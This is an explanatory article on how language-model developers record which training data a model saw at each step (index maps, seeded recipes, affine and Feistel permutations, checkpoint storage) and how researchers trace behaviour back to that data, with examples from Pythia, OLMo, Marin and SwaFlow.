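# Recording which training data a model saw at each step, and tracing its behaviour back to that data

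## What a record of training data order is and why researchers keep one

Most language models estimate how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text before it. Their behaviour comes from their parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers set during training. Training software passes a large body of text (the corpus) through the model in small portions and adjusts the parameters slightly after each one. A data-order record is any file or recipe from which a researcher can recover exactly which portion the software used at each step. With copies of the model saved during training, the researcher can state what text had gone into the model by a given point and examine the text that came just before a change in its behaviour.

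### How text enters a model

Training software first splits text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks, each with its own number. Documents differ in length and the hardware runs most efficiently on pieces of equal length, so the software usually joins documents end to end and cuts the result into sequences of a fixed number of tokens. This is called packing, and a single packed sequence may hold the last lines of a recipe, a whole news item and the start of a court judgment. The software then groups sequences into batches. Each training step uses one batch to update the model's parameters once. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) used sequences of 2,048 tokens and batches of 1,024 sequences, so each step processed 2,097,152 tokens and a full run of 143,000 steps processed just under 300 billion.

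Developers rarely train a model on text in the order they collected it. Most randomise the order, according to *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark for comparing language models. A computer's shuffle looks random, but it starts from a number called the seed, and the same code, seed and data will produce the same order again. Pythia's seed was 1234, the default of its training library. A developer can store the shuffled order as a list, called an index map, or use a formula, called a keyed permutation, to compute any position in it from the seed. One full pass through the corpus is called an epoch.

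A record of data order needs more than a list of documents in order. As *Paloma* points out, models train on packed sequences, so the data order of two runs matches only if they use the same sequences, and matches exactly only if each training step also uses the same number of sequences.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's parameters saved at a known training step. A full training state also includes what a developer needs to resume the run from that step, such as the optimizer's stored values and the position in the data.

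### Why a checkpoint depends on the order

In its simplest form the update at training step t is

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η ∇L(Bₜ; θₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the parameters, Bₜ for the batch, and L for the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts that batch. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the minus sign moves the parameters the other way. The learning rate η sets how far. Writing out the first steps gives

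θₜ = θ₀ − η ∇L(B₁; θ₀) − η ∇L(B₂; θ₁) − … − η ∇L(Bₜ; θₜ₋₁)

This sum includes every batch up to step t and none after it, so text that first enters the run after a checkpoint cannot have caused behaviour the checkpoint already has.

The sum also depends on the order of its terms, because each gradient is computed using the parameters produced by the earlier batches. Take a toy model with a single parameter that starts at 4, and a learning rate of 0.5. Batch A pulls the parameter towards 0 and batch B pulls it towards 10, each with a loss of half the squared distance. If A comes first, the parameter goes from 4 to 2 and then to 6. If B comes first, it goes from 4 to 7 and then to 3.5. In both cases the parameter finishes nearer the later batch's target. For a real model, swapping two neighbouring batches changes the result by approximately η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B), where η is the learning rate,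 g is each batch's gradient and H is its matrix of second derivatives, both at the starting point. With a small learning rate, one swap makes a very small difference. But a different shuffle rearranges every batch in the run, and only experiments can show whether the accumulated difference matters for behaviour.

Order also matters in real training for other reasons. Adam, the optimizer used to train Pythia, keeps running averages of past gradients, so a batch keeps influencing updates after its own step. Developers also usually change the learning rate during a run, so the same batch moves the parameters by different amounts early and late. *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models* (2025) therefore treats each order as producing its own sequence of parameter values from a shared starting point. Retraining the model would show directly what parameters another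 order produces, but the paper approximates them from values stored during one reference run.

### The corpus, the checkpoints and the link between them

Developers who describe a model as open may have published quite different things. If they published the corpus, anyone can search the text and count what is in it, but the corpus alone does not show when a document was used in training, or whether it was used at all. The Pile, the English-language collection used to train Pythia, holds 334 billion tokens under Pythia's tokenizer, and training stopped at 300 billion. Because roughly a tenth of the corpus was never used, Biderman and colleagues urge researchers to use the released data loaders rather than count over the whole Pile.

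Checkpoints let a researcher test the same model at many points in training. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used about 20 checkpoints for each of several open models to study the order in which abilities emerge. A study like this can show that an ability appeared between two checkpoints, but listing the text the model saw in that interval requires a record that links checkpoints to the corpus.

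The record of data order is easy to overlook because it looks like a by-product of the training data and the checkpoints. *LLM360* (2023), a paper that accompanied a set of fully open models, surveys open models and scores separately whether the data is available, whether intermediate checkpoints were released, and whether the data sequence can be reproduced. It finds that developers had disclosed less and less over time.

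### Pythia

The research group EleutherAI designed its Pythia suite to meet a requirement that Biderman and colleagues called "training provenance". This means a suite must release intermediate checkpoints, train all its models on the same data in the same order, and let researchers connect each checkpoint with the exact data used to train it. Biderman and colleagues found no existing suite that did this and was also publicly accessible and consistently designed across model sizes. The table shows the main obstacles they noted and the number of checkpoints they counted for each suite, based on the model with the fewest.

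| Suite | Models | Fewest checkpoints per model | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 1 | Final model only |
| GPT-3 | 4 | 1 | Paid, restricted access; the models on offer differ from those in the original paper |
| GPT-Neo | 6 | 30 | Data set-up and order differ between models |
| OPT | 9 | 2 | Corpus not public |
| T5 | 5 | 1 | Developers released code to build the corpus; others ran it and published the result |
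| BLOOM | 5 | 8 | Corpus available on application; small undocumented differences in order |
| Pythia | 8 | 154 | |

A training run can depart from its planned data order, so the plan alone is not a reliable record of the order the run followed. BLOOM's developers mostly used a known and consistent order, but when training became unstable, they rewound the run and skipped the offending text without documenting what they had skipped.

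EleutherAI trained Pythia models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. It trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a version without near-duplicate documents. All sizes trained on the same version saw the data in the same order. Each model has 154 checkpoints: the untrained model, ten early ones at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps after that. The version without near-duplicates has 207 billion tokens, so the models trained on it went through it about one and a half times. The second pass differed from the first because packing can cut the same documents into different sequences, according to *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024).

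Alongside the models, EleutherAI released the data files and a script that rebuilds the contents of every batch. It also trained all the models with the same batch size, so that a given step number corresponds to the same text at every model size. In the first release, three sizes had used batches twice as large, and the checkpoint labelled "step1000" of the 1.4-billion-parameter model is really step 500, according to the project's documentation as copied on ecosyste.ms. EleutherAI retrained the whole suite to remove this and other inconsistencies. The two rounds of training together took 544,280 hours of computing on A100 processors.

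Other work soon relied on this record. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) used Pythia because all its models saw their training data in the same public order. The GPT-Neo models had slightly different training data, some BLOOM models had only three partly trained checkpoints, and Cerebras-GPT, another suite trained on the Pile, had no such checkpoints. The study comes from members of the Pythia team, so it is not independent evidence, but the obstacles it lists are facts about the other models.

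The suite has two limits that affect all later research using it. First, the published data order may not match every checkpoint. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* left out the 2.8-billion-parameter models after finding a potential mismatch between their checkpoints and the data order. Second, the original suite has only one run per size on each version of the corpus, so researchers can learn what happened under one order but not how much would have changed under another. Biderman and colleagues estimated that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million and decided against training them. EleutherAI later trained nine more seeds for five small models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters.

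### Later suites that supply the link

According to EleutherAI's documentation, Pythia inspired several later projects, including LLM360's models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo. LLM360's 65-billion-parameter model has 140 intermediate checkpoints, and *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a release of the exact training sequence, divided into one chunk per checkpoint. OLMo's training code saves the data order in a global index file. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) continued training an OLMo 2 model with added documents mixed into the data, and found that this file matched the indices logged during the run.

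The practice has also spread beyond models that predict the next token. *SwaFlow* (Oba, Mizuki and colleagues, November 2026) released models that learn to recover text from continuous noise, in four sizes from 150 million to 3 billion parameters, with next-token models at the three smaller sizes for comparison. All runs share one data order and one batch size. The release includes 386 full training states and code that can look up the documents behind any training step or checkpoint. Because the learning rate stays constant after a short warm-up, two checkpoints from the same run differ only in their training data, which removes one of the complications described above.

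### The case for studying training as a process

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) make the most general argument for this kind of work in *Position*. They hold that a trained model is a snapshot of a process, and that research has concentrated on the snapshot. Developers tend to correct a model's misbehaviour after training, which the paper compares with the film industry's habit of leaving mistakes to be fixed in post-production. One of their examples is DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which drew mostly white men when asked for a chief executive. OpenAI responded by secretly adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' requests. This made the pictures more varied but left the association inside the model unchanged.

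Researchers can instead ask why the model developed a behaviour. The paper proposes judging progress by three abilities, in ascending order: predicting a property before a run ends, intervening while the run is going wrong, and designing a run that produces the desired property. So far prediction works well mainly for the loss, which developers can forecast from model size and computing budget.

Some of the paper's evidence does not require a record of data order. For example, it cites the discovery that induction heads, components that help a model continue patterns in its input, form abruptly early in training, which researchers can see from a series of checkpoints alone. They need the record when they study the effects of the data themselves. They might ask whether models retain text better if it came late in training, or whether accuracy on a subject rises with the number of times its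 terms have appeared so far in training. They might also ask whether a bias would shrink if a developer changed the pronouns in the data for the last stretch of training and ran that stretch again. The Pythia team tested a version of each question in its first paper.

The position paper's argument bears most directly on order when it turns to attribution, the attempt to identify the training examples most responsible for a behaviour. Biderman and colleagues separate two questions that researchers often confuse. The first is how much an example contributes when the data are reshuffled and the model retrained. The second is how much it contributed to this particular model, given its actual training history. The answers can differ because later data have more influence, and the second question makes little sense without a record of that history.

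The paper also answers several objections. Some engineers think experiments, benchmarks and later corrections are enough as long as systems keep improving. The paper replies that such corrections give no warning of failures and often do not carry over to the next scale. People who work on safety may prefer measures that reduce harm now. The paper largely agrees, and asks only that research on training supplement those measures. It is less persuasive against the view that AI systems can do the research themselves, even if people cannot follow the reasoning. It warns that this would confuse optimisation with understanding, but offers no evidence that automated research has failed to find causes. An automated researcher would also need to know what went into a checkpoint, as a human would.

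### Why searching the corpus answers a different question

A search engine over the corpus can find training text that matches a model's response, but it doesn't replace a record of the order in which the model saw that text. The most developed example is *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), built for the OLMo models. It finds the longest runs of words in a response that occur verbatim in 4.6 trillion tokens of training text. It keeps the passages least likely to occur by chance, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance. To make this fast, the system sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it. Tracing an average response takes about four and a half seconds.

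An alphabetically sorted index makes a phrase easy to find but doesn't show when the model saw it. A match shows only that the words exist in the training data. The dataset that holds the document indicates at most the broad stage of training, and even that can mislead, because the index leaves out mid-training sources that had already appeared in pre-training. A match also isn't evidence that the document influenced the output. A model may produce a common phrase because of thousands of similar passages, or learn a fact from documents that word it differently and so never match. Liu and colleagues themselves warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output. With a data-order record, a researcher could then find the training step at which the model saw each document and compare the checkpoints before and after it.

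## Ways to record the order, and what they cost to store

A developer can save the batches themselves, an index map that points into the corpus, or a recipe that software can use to recompute the order. For Pythia, the batches take about 600 GB and the simplest index map about 0.6 GB, while a recipe can fit in a small text file. A smaller record depends on more things staying unchanged, including the corpus files, the tokenizer and the training software.

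### Saving the batches

The most direct record is a copy of the tokens in the order the model received them. EleutherAI's *pile-standard-pythia-preshuffled* is such a copy for the Pythia models trained on the full Pile. It consists of 20 files of 30 GB each, one of 78.3 MB, and an index file of 1.76 GB.

Pythia's training settings determine the size of the files. Training ran for 143,000 steps of 1,024 sequences each, or 146,432,000 sequences. Each sequence in the files has 2,049 tokens. Each token takes 2 bytes, which can represent 65,536 values, enough for Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The total is 600,078,336,000 bytes, which matches the published file sizes.

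In *Batch Viewer : Why Sequence Length 2049?*, prakharg24 (2023) asked Pythia's developers on GitHub about the extra token, since Pythia's sequences are 2,048 tokens long. Hailey Schoelkopf, one of the developers, explained that the model predicts each token from those before it, so 2,048 predictions need 2,049 tokens. The software feeds in the first 2,048 and compares the predictions with the last 2,048. Schoelkopf also explained that, counting from zero, sequence j of step k is entry 1,024k + j.

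This record shows what the model saw, but not always where the text came from. EleutherAI did not keep source labels when it tokenized the Pile, so the files do not show whether a passage came from arXiv or Wikipedia. Document boundaries are also hard to recover. Schoelkopf wrote that a special token separated the documents, but users found no such token in the files for the version without near-duplicates, and one later concluded that the Pythia runs had not used it. Having the saved batches let users discover that the description was wrong.

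Saved batches contain the whole training text, so a developer can publish them only if the corpus's licence permits it. Their total size also grows with the length of the run. SwaFlow's longest run used 4 trillion tokens, which would take 8 TB at 2 bytes per token.

### Saving an index map

An index map stores numbers in place of text. Pythia's training library, GPT-NeoX, shuffled the data with code from Megatron, a training library from the chip company NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *datasets package* documents the three lists this code builds:

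- The document index lists the documents in shuffled order.
- The sample index shows where to cut the joined documents into sequences. Each entry gives a position in the document index and a number of tokens into that document.
- The shuffle index puts the finished sequences into a new random order.

NVIDIA gives an example with sequences of 1,024 tokens. The document index begins 8, 8, 9, 6, 7, 5, 8. Document 8 can appear twice in a row because the software repeats the documents for several epochs and shuffles all the copies together. The shuffle index begins with 4, so training starts with sequence 4. To find its text, the software looks up entries 4 and 5 of the sample index, which are (5, 300) and (6, 24). Positions in the document index count from zero, so position 5 holds document 5 and position 6 holds document 8. Document 5 has 1,300 tokens, so the sequence is its last 1,000 tokens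 followed by the first 24 tokens of document 8.

When developers mix several datasets, the same software needs two more lists. The first identifies the dataset that supplies each sequence, and the second identifies which of that dataset's sequences to use. The software builds both lists by repeatedly drawing from the dataset that is furthest below its intended share.

A single list of Pythia's 146,432,000 sequences, at 4 bytes per entry, would take 0.59 GB. The real files take about 2.8 GB per order. EleutherAI's *Pile Preshuffled Seeds* contains the maps for ten orders, each with a document index of 842 MB, a sample index of 1.3 GB and a shuffle index of 649 MB. The shuffle index alone has room for about 162 million entries, because it covers the whole Pile, including the part that training never reached. All ten orders share a 4.21 GB file that describes the tokenized corpus. The whole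 collection comes to 32.1 GB, whereas ten copies of the batches would take 6 TB.

According to EleutherAI's description, the names of these files contain 1234, the base seed used to generate the maps, and only the directory names, seed0 to seed9, distinguish the ten orders. If someone copies a file out of its directory, its name no longer shows which run it belongs to.

The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) uses a simpler scheme for its OLMo models. The software numbers the fixed-length sequences, shuffles the numbers and saves them in global_indices.npy, one file per epoch. To find the sequences in a batch, a researcher reads the part of the file that covers that batch. OLMo 1B trained on 3 trillion tokens in sequences of 2,048, so recording the order takes about 1.46 billion entries, or 5.9 GB.

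AI2 has since replaced its original training code with a library called OLMo-core. OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.data.data_loader* shows how the library builds the current version of the file. The library lists the numbers from zero upwards and shuffles them with a random-number generator whose starting value is the seed plus the epoch number. For the same dataset, the second epoch under seed 5 therefore has the same order as the first epoch under seed 6, so neighbouring seeds are a poor choice for comparing independent orders over several epochs. The 4-byte entries limit a dataset to about 4.29 billion sequences, which is 8.8 trillion tokens at a sequence length of 2,048.

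An index map works only with the exact dataset it was made for. Suppose an entry points to sequence 7,000,000 in the corpus, and someone adds a file of 1,000 sequences at the front. Every later sequence shifts by 1,000 places, so the entry now points to different text, and the map contains no record of the change. Changing the tokenizer or sequence length has the same effect. OLMo-core saves a fingerprint of the dataset with each checkpoint. If the fingerprint has changed when someone resumes the run, the software stops with an error, though the user can choose to continue anyway. MaxText, Google's training library, computes a similar fingerprint from the sequence length, the number format, the tokenizer and the list of files.

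### Saving a recipe

A recipe contains the inputs to the calculation that produced the order, including the seed, the shuffling method, the share of each dataset, the batch size, the tokenizer and the software version. It must also name one fixed version of the corpus. It helps to include a checksum for each file, which is a short value computed from the file's contents that almost certainly changes if any part of the file changes.

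The recipe should also include the packing method, because different methods can produce different sequences from the same documents. OLMo-core's *Datasets and Data loading* describes several. Suppose four documents have 4, 5, 2 and 1 tokens, and each sequence holds 6. If the software joins the documents in order and cuts the result every 6 tokens, the first sequence holds the first document and 2 tokens of the second document, and the second sequence holds the rest. OLMo-core can instead place the longest documents first and fill the remaining gaps with shorter ones. The documents of 5 and 1 tokens then share one sequence, those of 4 and 2 share the other, and no document is split.

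Recipes often fail because the text the model saw differs from the text the recipe describes. This happened with the 32-billion-parameter model from Marin, an open project that trains language models. A collection of mathematics data included test questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The developers changed their processing code to remove the file containing the questions, but training used a processed copy stored before the change. Anyone who rebuilt the data from the corrected code would have concluded that the model had never seen the test questions. A checksum of the processed files would have revealed the difference.

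Pinning the corpus may not be enough to fix the training sequence. SwaFlow's corpus, Dolma 3 Mix, has some repeated passages in its web text marked for removal but no instructions for removing them. Oba and colleagues left them in. The marked passages occur in 14.3% of the web documents but make up only 1.63% of the text. Two teams could therefore start from identical files and the same seed, handle these passages differently, and end up with different sequences.

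### Shuffling with a formula

An ordinary shuffle has to produce the whole list before anyone can be sure which item is in the millionth place. A keyed permutation computes that item directly. It has to place every sequence exactly once, with no repeats and no gaps. The simplest formula that does this is the affine map:

p(x) = (a·x + b) mod N

Here x is a position in training, N is the number of sequences, and p(x) is the number of the sequence at that position. The operation mod N keeps the remainder after division by N. The numbers a and b come from the seed, and a must share no factor with N except 1, so that no two positions lead to the same sequence. If two different positions x and y did, a·(x − y) would be a multiple of N. Since a shares no factor with N except 1, x − y would also be a multiple of N, which is impossible for two different positions between 0 and N − 1.

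With N = 12, b = 0 and two choices of a, the orders are:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| a = 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |

Both choices are valid, but a = 1 leaves the sequences in their original order. Changing b only makes the order start somewhere else. With a = 4, which shares a factor with 12, the formula would give 0, 4, 8 and then 0 again, so most sequences would never appear.

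To find when the model saw sequence 7, a researcher can reverse the map by multiplying 7 by the number that undoes multiplication by 5. In this case that number is also 5, because 5 × 5 = 25 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. Multiplying 7 by 5 gives 35, which leaves a remainder of 11, so the model saw sequence 7 at position 11.

The weakness of the affine map is its regularity, since each sequence number is the previous one plus a, modulo N. If a is very small or very large compared with N, neighbouring sequences in the corpus stay close together in training. Marin changed its shuffling method partway through the 32-billion-parameter run after suspecting this problem.

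### How a Feistel network shuffles

Marin switched to a Feistel network, a method that comes from cryptography. It writes each position as a binary number, splits the digits into a left half L and a right half R, and mixes the halves over several rounds. One round is

new L = R

new R = L XOR F(R, k)

The key k comes from the seed, and F is any function that turns R and k into a number of the right size. XOR compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match. Applying XOR twice with the same number restores the original.

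For a round with four-digit binary numbers, let F(R, k) be the remainder when R² + k is divided by 4, and let k = 3. Position 2 is 0010 in binary, so its left half L is 00 and its right half R is 10. R is 2 in decimal, and 2² + 3 = 7 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, so F(R, k) is 11 in binary. The new left half is the old right half, 10. The new right half is L XOR F(R, k), or 00 XOR 11, which is 11. Together they make 1011, which is 11 in decimal, so position 2 maps to sequence 11.

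To reverse the round, we start from 1011. Its left half, 10, is the old right half, R. Because we know R, we can compute F again, which gives 11 as before. XORing that with the right half of 1011, which is also 11, gives 00, the old left half, so the original number is 0010.

No step requires reversing F. In this example F cannot be reversed, because R = 0 and R = 2 both give 3. According to the documentation of smallperm, a small software package for shuffling, the purpose of a Feistel network is to turn a function that cannot be inverted into a permutation, which can. The package can find the item at any position, or the position of any item, in constant time and constant memory. With a stored index map, finding when a sequence entered training requires searching the list or building a second one.

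One round does not mix the numbers well. Positions 2, 6, 10 and 14 all have the right half 10 in binary, so they map to sequences 8 to 11. Further rounds with different keys break up such groups.

A basic Feistel network also needs a range that is a power of two, such as 16, and few corpora have such a number of sequences. One solution is to apply the network again whenever the result is too large. If the corpus has only 12 sequences, numbered 0 to 11, position 3 first maps to 12, which does not exist. Applying the same round to 12 gives 0, so position 3 gets sequence 0. No two positions can end at the same sequence, because each step can be reversed.

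### Levanter's data loader

Marin trains its models with Levanter, a library designed to give the same batches in the same order even if the number of machines changes. According to Levanter's *Data Loader Design*, the library also has to resume quickly and, where possible, begin training while other processes are still preparing the data. These aims are easier to meet if the order is computed from a formula than if it is stored as a list. With a formula, the software can resume at step 50,000 by computing the next batch directly, without going through the previous 50,000.

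Levanter first builds a store of tokenized documents from the corpus files, called shards. It takes a fixed number of documents from each shard in turn and numbers them. The numbering therefore depends on how the corpus is divided into files. If someone splits the same documents into a different number of files, document 1,000 may be a different one, and the correct seed will then produce the wrong order.

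A full shuffle could place any sequence in the first batch, including one from a file the software has not yet processed. Levanter therefore offers era shuffling, which divides the sequences into fixed-size groups called eras and shuffles within each one. With eras of four sequences, training uses sequences 0 to 3 in random order, then 4 to 7, then 8 to 11. Training can start as soon as the first era is ready. But text from the beginning of the corpus will always come early in training, which could make it harder to study how timing affects learning. The recipe must also include the era length.

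Mixing several datasets creates a different difficulty. If the software chose a dataset at random for each sequence, finding a dataset's next sequence would require counting how many it had already supplied. Levanter avoids this by fixing how many sequences each dataset supplies per block, which contains 2,048 sequences by default, according to its *Dataset Format Reference*. If dataset A has a share of 70%, it supplies 1,434 sequences per block, after rounding. After 1,000 blocks it has supplied 1,434,000, so its next sequence is number 1,434,000, counting from zero. The software can then use a permutation to find the text that number refers to.

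The recipe should include the block size, because the software rounds each dataset's share of a block to a whole number of sequences. A dataset with a share of 0.5% should supply 10.24 sequences per block. If the software uses 10, the dataset will have supplied 10,000 sequences after 1,000 blocks, rather than the 10,240 calculated from the exact share. Someone who knows the shares but not the block size will therefore look in the wrong place in the dataset. Levanter also lets developers change the shares at chosen steps, so the recipe should include those steps too.

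A setting that the developer leaves blank can be just as important. According to Levanter's reference, a shuffle with no named method uses the affine map, but this default will change because the Feistel network is better. The same configuration file would then produce a different order under the new version, so a developer should save every setting, including the defaults, and record the exact version of the code.

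### What SwaFlow releases

SwaFlow's record combines a formula with enough information to trace each sequence back to its source. Oba and colleagues released four parts:

- The build plan contains the seed, the share of each dataset, the arrangement of the shards and the settings of the keyed permutation.
- The input ledger lists the corpus files with their locations, their version and their checksums.
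- The held-out split identifies text that the training runs never used, so researchers can test any checkpoint on unseen text.
- The document index records, for every shard, where each document begins and ends and which row of the source file it came from.

All runs use batches of 4,096 sequences. Counting from zero, step t uses positions 4,096t up to, but not including, 4,096(t + 1). The order does not depend on how many processors share the work, because they all take their sequences from one list of positions. MaxText's *OLMo numpy pipeline (dataset_type=olmo_grain)* instead describes a pipeline in which each item depends on the seed, the step and the machine's portion of the data. A record of such a run must also include how the software divided the data among the machines.

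Each SwaFlow shard comes from a single input file, so a file and a row number are enough to identify a document. SwaFlow's lookup tool needs only the plan and the document index, not a rebuilt copy of the training data, and the code includes checks on the result. This avoids a problem with Pythia's saved batches, which lack source labels. A stored list of SwaFlow's order would also have been small enough to keep, at 3.9 GB for the 2 trillion tokens that the main runs used.

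### Events that the planned order leaves out

Changes made during a run, like the text that BLOOM's developers skipped, do not appear in an index map or recipe written beforehand, so a developer also has to log them. Marin's 32-billion-parameter model, for example, started with batches of 8,192 sequences. At step 18,500 the team had fewer processors available and reduced the batch to 7,680 so that the work would divide evenly among them. At step 21,010, after moving to other hardware, they returned to 8,192. A researcher who assumed a constant batch size would miscount by 512 sequences at each of the 2,510 steps in between, and their place in the data order would be off by 1,285,120 sequences at every later step.

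A sequence can also enter a batch without affecting the parameters. Partway through the run, Marin began to skip any update that was unusually large compared with recent ones. By default, MaxText's OLMo pipeline ignores the loss on sequences with 32 or more repetitions of a short string of tokens. In both cases, the data-order record lists text that the model processed but did not learn from at that step.

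A log also needs to record which checkpoint each part of the run started from, because a run may restart from an earlier one. Marin trained from step 160,000 to 192,000, found the contaminated mathematics data and other faults, then went back to step 160,000 and trained the last part again with a different mixture. A log that only listed every batch in the order the computers processed it would include about a trillion tokens from the abandoned attempt, which did not contribute to the final model.

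Some models have more than one training history. According to AI2's *OLMo* documentation, the developers ran the second stage of OLMo 2 7B's training three times, with 50 billion tokens in three different orders, and averaged the resulting parameters. A complete record of the final model must include all three orders and the method of averaging.

### The cost of the checkpoints

For large models, checkpoints take far more space than any record of data order. A checkpoint that holds only the weights commonly takes 2 bytes per parameter. A full training state often takes 14 bytes per parameter, made up of the 2-byte weight, a more precise 4-byte copy of it, and two 4-byte averages that the Adam optimizer uses. The data position and random-number state add very little. For a model with 12 billion parameters, one checkpoint therefore takes 24 GB as weights alone and 168 GB as a full training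 state.

The table uses these assumptions for Pythia's largest model and its 154 checkpoints.

| What the developer stores | Bytes assumed | Total size |
|---|---|---|
| One list of sequence numbers | 4 per sequence | 0.59 GB |
| EleutherAI's three index files for one order | published sizes | 2.8 GB |
| All tokens in training order | 2 per token | 600 GB |
| 154 checkpoints, weights only | 2 per parameter | 3.7 TB |
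| 154 full training states | 14 per parameter | 25.9 TB |

The weights take about 6,300 times as much space as the list of sequence numbers, so a developer with room for even one checkpoint can easily store the list. Whether the weights take more space than saved batches depends on the size of the model. The 154 checkpoints of Pythia's smallest model, with 70 million parameters, take about 22 GB as weights, much less than the 600 GB of tokens. The checkpoints and the batches take equal space at about 2 billion parameters. But all models trained on the same data in the same order can share one copy of the batches, while each needs its own checkpoints.

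By the same arithmetic, SwaFlow's 386 released states come to about 5.8 TB if each state takes 12 bytes per parameter: 4 for the parameter itself and 4 for each of Adam's two averages. The team saved a state every 20 billion tokens, but for most of each run it released only every second one.

### How checkpoint spacing limits the answer

The data-order record can identify the sequences in a single step, but a researcher can observe the model only at checkpoints. Pythia's regular checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, which is 1,024,000 sequences or about 2.1 billion tokens. If an ability is absent at one checkpoint and present at the next, the researcher can use the record to identify the roughly one million sequences the model saw in between, but can't tell from it which of them mattered or whether the ability had been building up from earlier text.

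Other suites have wider gaps between checkpoints than Pythia. AI2 released OLMo 2 checkpoints at least every 1,000 steps, which is about 4.2 billion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model. In most of the SwaFlow release, consecutive saved states are 40 billion tokens apart. At 2,048 tokens per sequence, that is about 19.5 million sequences, 19 times as many as between Pythia's regular checkpoints.

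Pythia's early checkpoints are much closer together. One batch of 1,024 sequences separates step 1 from step 2, and 256 batches separate step 256 from step 512. This makes it easier to trace behaviour that develops quickly at the start of training. Keeping a checkpoint at every step would be far too expensive for most developers, because 143,000 copies of the 12-billion-parameter model's weights would take 3.4 petabytes.

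Saving weights often and full training states less often takes less storage. For the same model, the usual 154 sets of weights plus a full state every 10,000 steps would take about 6 TB, compared with 25.9 TB for a full state at every checkpoint. A researcher who found an interesting change could then go back to the nearest full state and rerun that part of training, saving more checkpoints.

### Recording reinforcement learning

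Index maps and recipes work only if the training text exists before the run begins. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of the text itself. It receives a prompt and writes one or more responses, a program or another model gives each response a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A seed and a list of prompts are not enough to recover these responses, because small numerical differences between two runs can change one sampled token, and the rest of the response may then differ too. The responses also depend on the model's current parameters, so a change to one update can affect all the text the model generates later in training.

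The developer therefore has to save the responses during the run, along with the prompts, the rewards and the settings used to generate the text. The developer must also record which version of the model wrote each response. Many systems generate text on one group of processors while updating the parameters on another, so a response may come from a version several updates old.

The probability that the model gave to each token is needed too, because many training methods use it to decide how much the token affects the update. They compute the ratio

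r = p_new / p_old

where p_old is the token's probability when the model generated it and p_new is its probability under the parameters now in training. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.20 when the model wrote it and now has a probability of 0.30. The ratio is 1.5. PPO, a widely used method, often limits this ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2, so that no single batch changes the model too much. If the response scored better than expected, the token has passed the limit and adds nothing to the main part of the update. Someone who had only the text and the reward would wrongly assume that it did. Recomputing the old probability from a checkpoint may not give the same number, because the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can round their calculations differently.

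Some methods also compare several responses to the same prompt. If four responses receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, training encourages the first and discourages the others. If all four receive 1, none is better than the average, so in the simplest version none contributes to the reward-based update. The record therefore has to keep the whole group together, including responses the software later discarded.

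These records are larger than an index map but still manageable. A run of 1,000 steps with 512 prompts per step, 8 responses per prompt and 4,000 tokens per response produces about 16.4 billion tokens. With 4 bytes for each token and 4 for its probability, the record takes 131 GB. Each response needs 32,000 bytes, while an index map needs 4 bytes for each sequence of ordinary training text. Saving the weights of a 12-billion-parameter model after every step would take 24 TB, so a developer would more likely record the model's version number for each response and keep only some checkpoints.

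## Looking up the data behind a checkpoint, and checking the answer

If the training text existed before the run began, finding the text behind a checkpoint takes two lookups. The checkpoint's step number gives a range of positions in the data order, and the packing index gives the documents at those positions. Converting the step number to positions is easy if the batch size never changed, nobody restarted the run, and the software went through the corpus only once.

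### From a checkpoint to its sequences

Let B be the number of sequences in a batch, and count steps and positions from zero. Step t uses positions tB to (t + 1)B − 1. Checkpoint s holds the parameters after s updates, so the model has trained on batches 0 to s − 1, or sB sequences.

Pythia's batches have 1,024 sequences. By checkpoint 3,000, a Pythia model had trained on batches 0 to 2,999, which is 3,072,000 sequences or about 6.3 billion tokens. By checkpoint 2,000, it had trained on 2,048,000 sequences. Between the two checkpoints, it therefore trained on batches 2,000 to 2,999, which contain the sequences at positions 2,048,000 to 3,071,999. Batch 2,000 is included because checkpoint 2,000 holds the model's parameters from just before it trained on that batch.

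A researcher can also start from a piece of text and find which checkpoints were saved after the model trained on it. Dividing the text's position in the training order by the batch size gives the batch number, and the remainder gives the text's place within that batch. With a batch size of 1,024, position 2,500,000 is at place 416 in batch 2,441, so checkpoint 2,000 is the last regular checkpoint before the model saw the text and checkpoint 3,000 is the first one after.

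The Hugging Face user pietrolesci has already divided the data this way for the Pythia models trained on the deduplicated Pile (the version without near-duplicates). Each of the dataset's 143 files contains the 1,000 batches between one regular checkpoint and the next, with every sequence labelled with its batch number. For example, train-003000.parquet contains batches 2,000 to 2,999. Researchers can query the files online without downloading them. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* uses such a lookup to choose its test text. The researchers picked 10 batches at random from each of 95 intervals between checkpoints, then 10 sequences from each batch, for a total of 9,500 sequences with known training steps.

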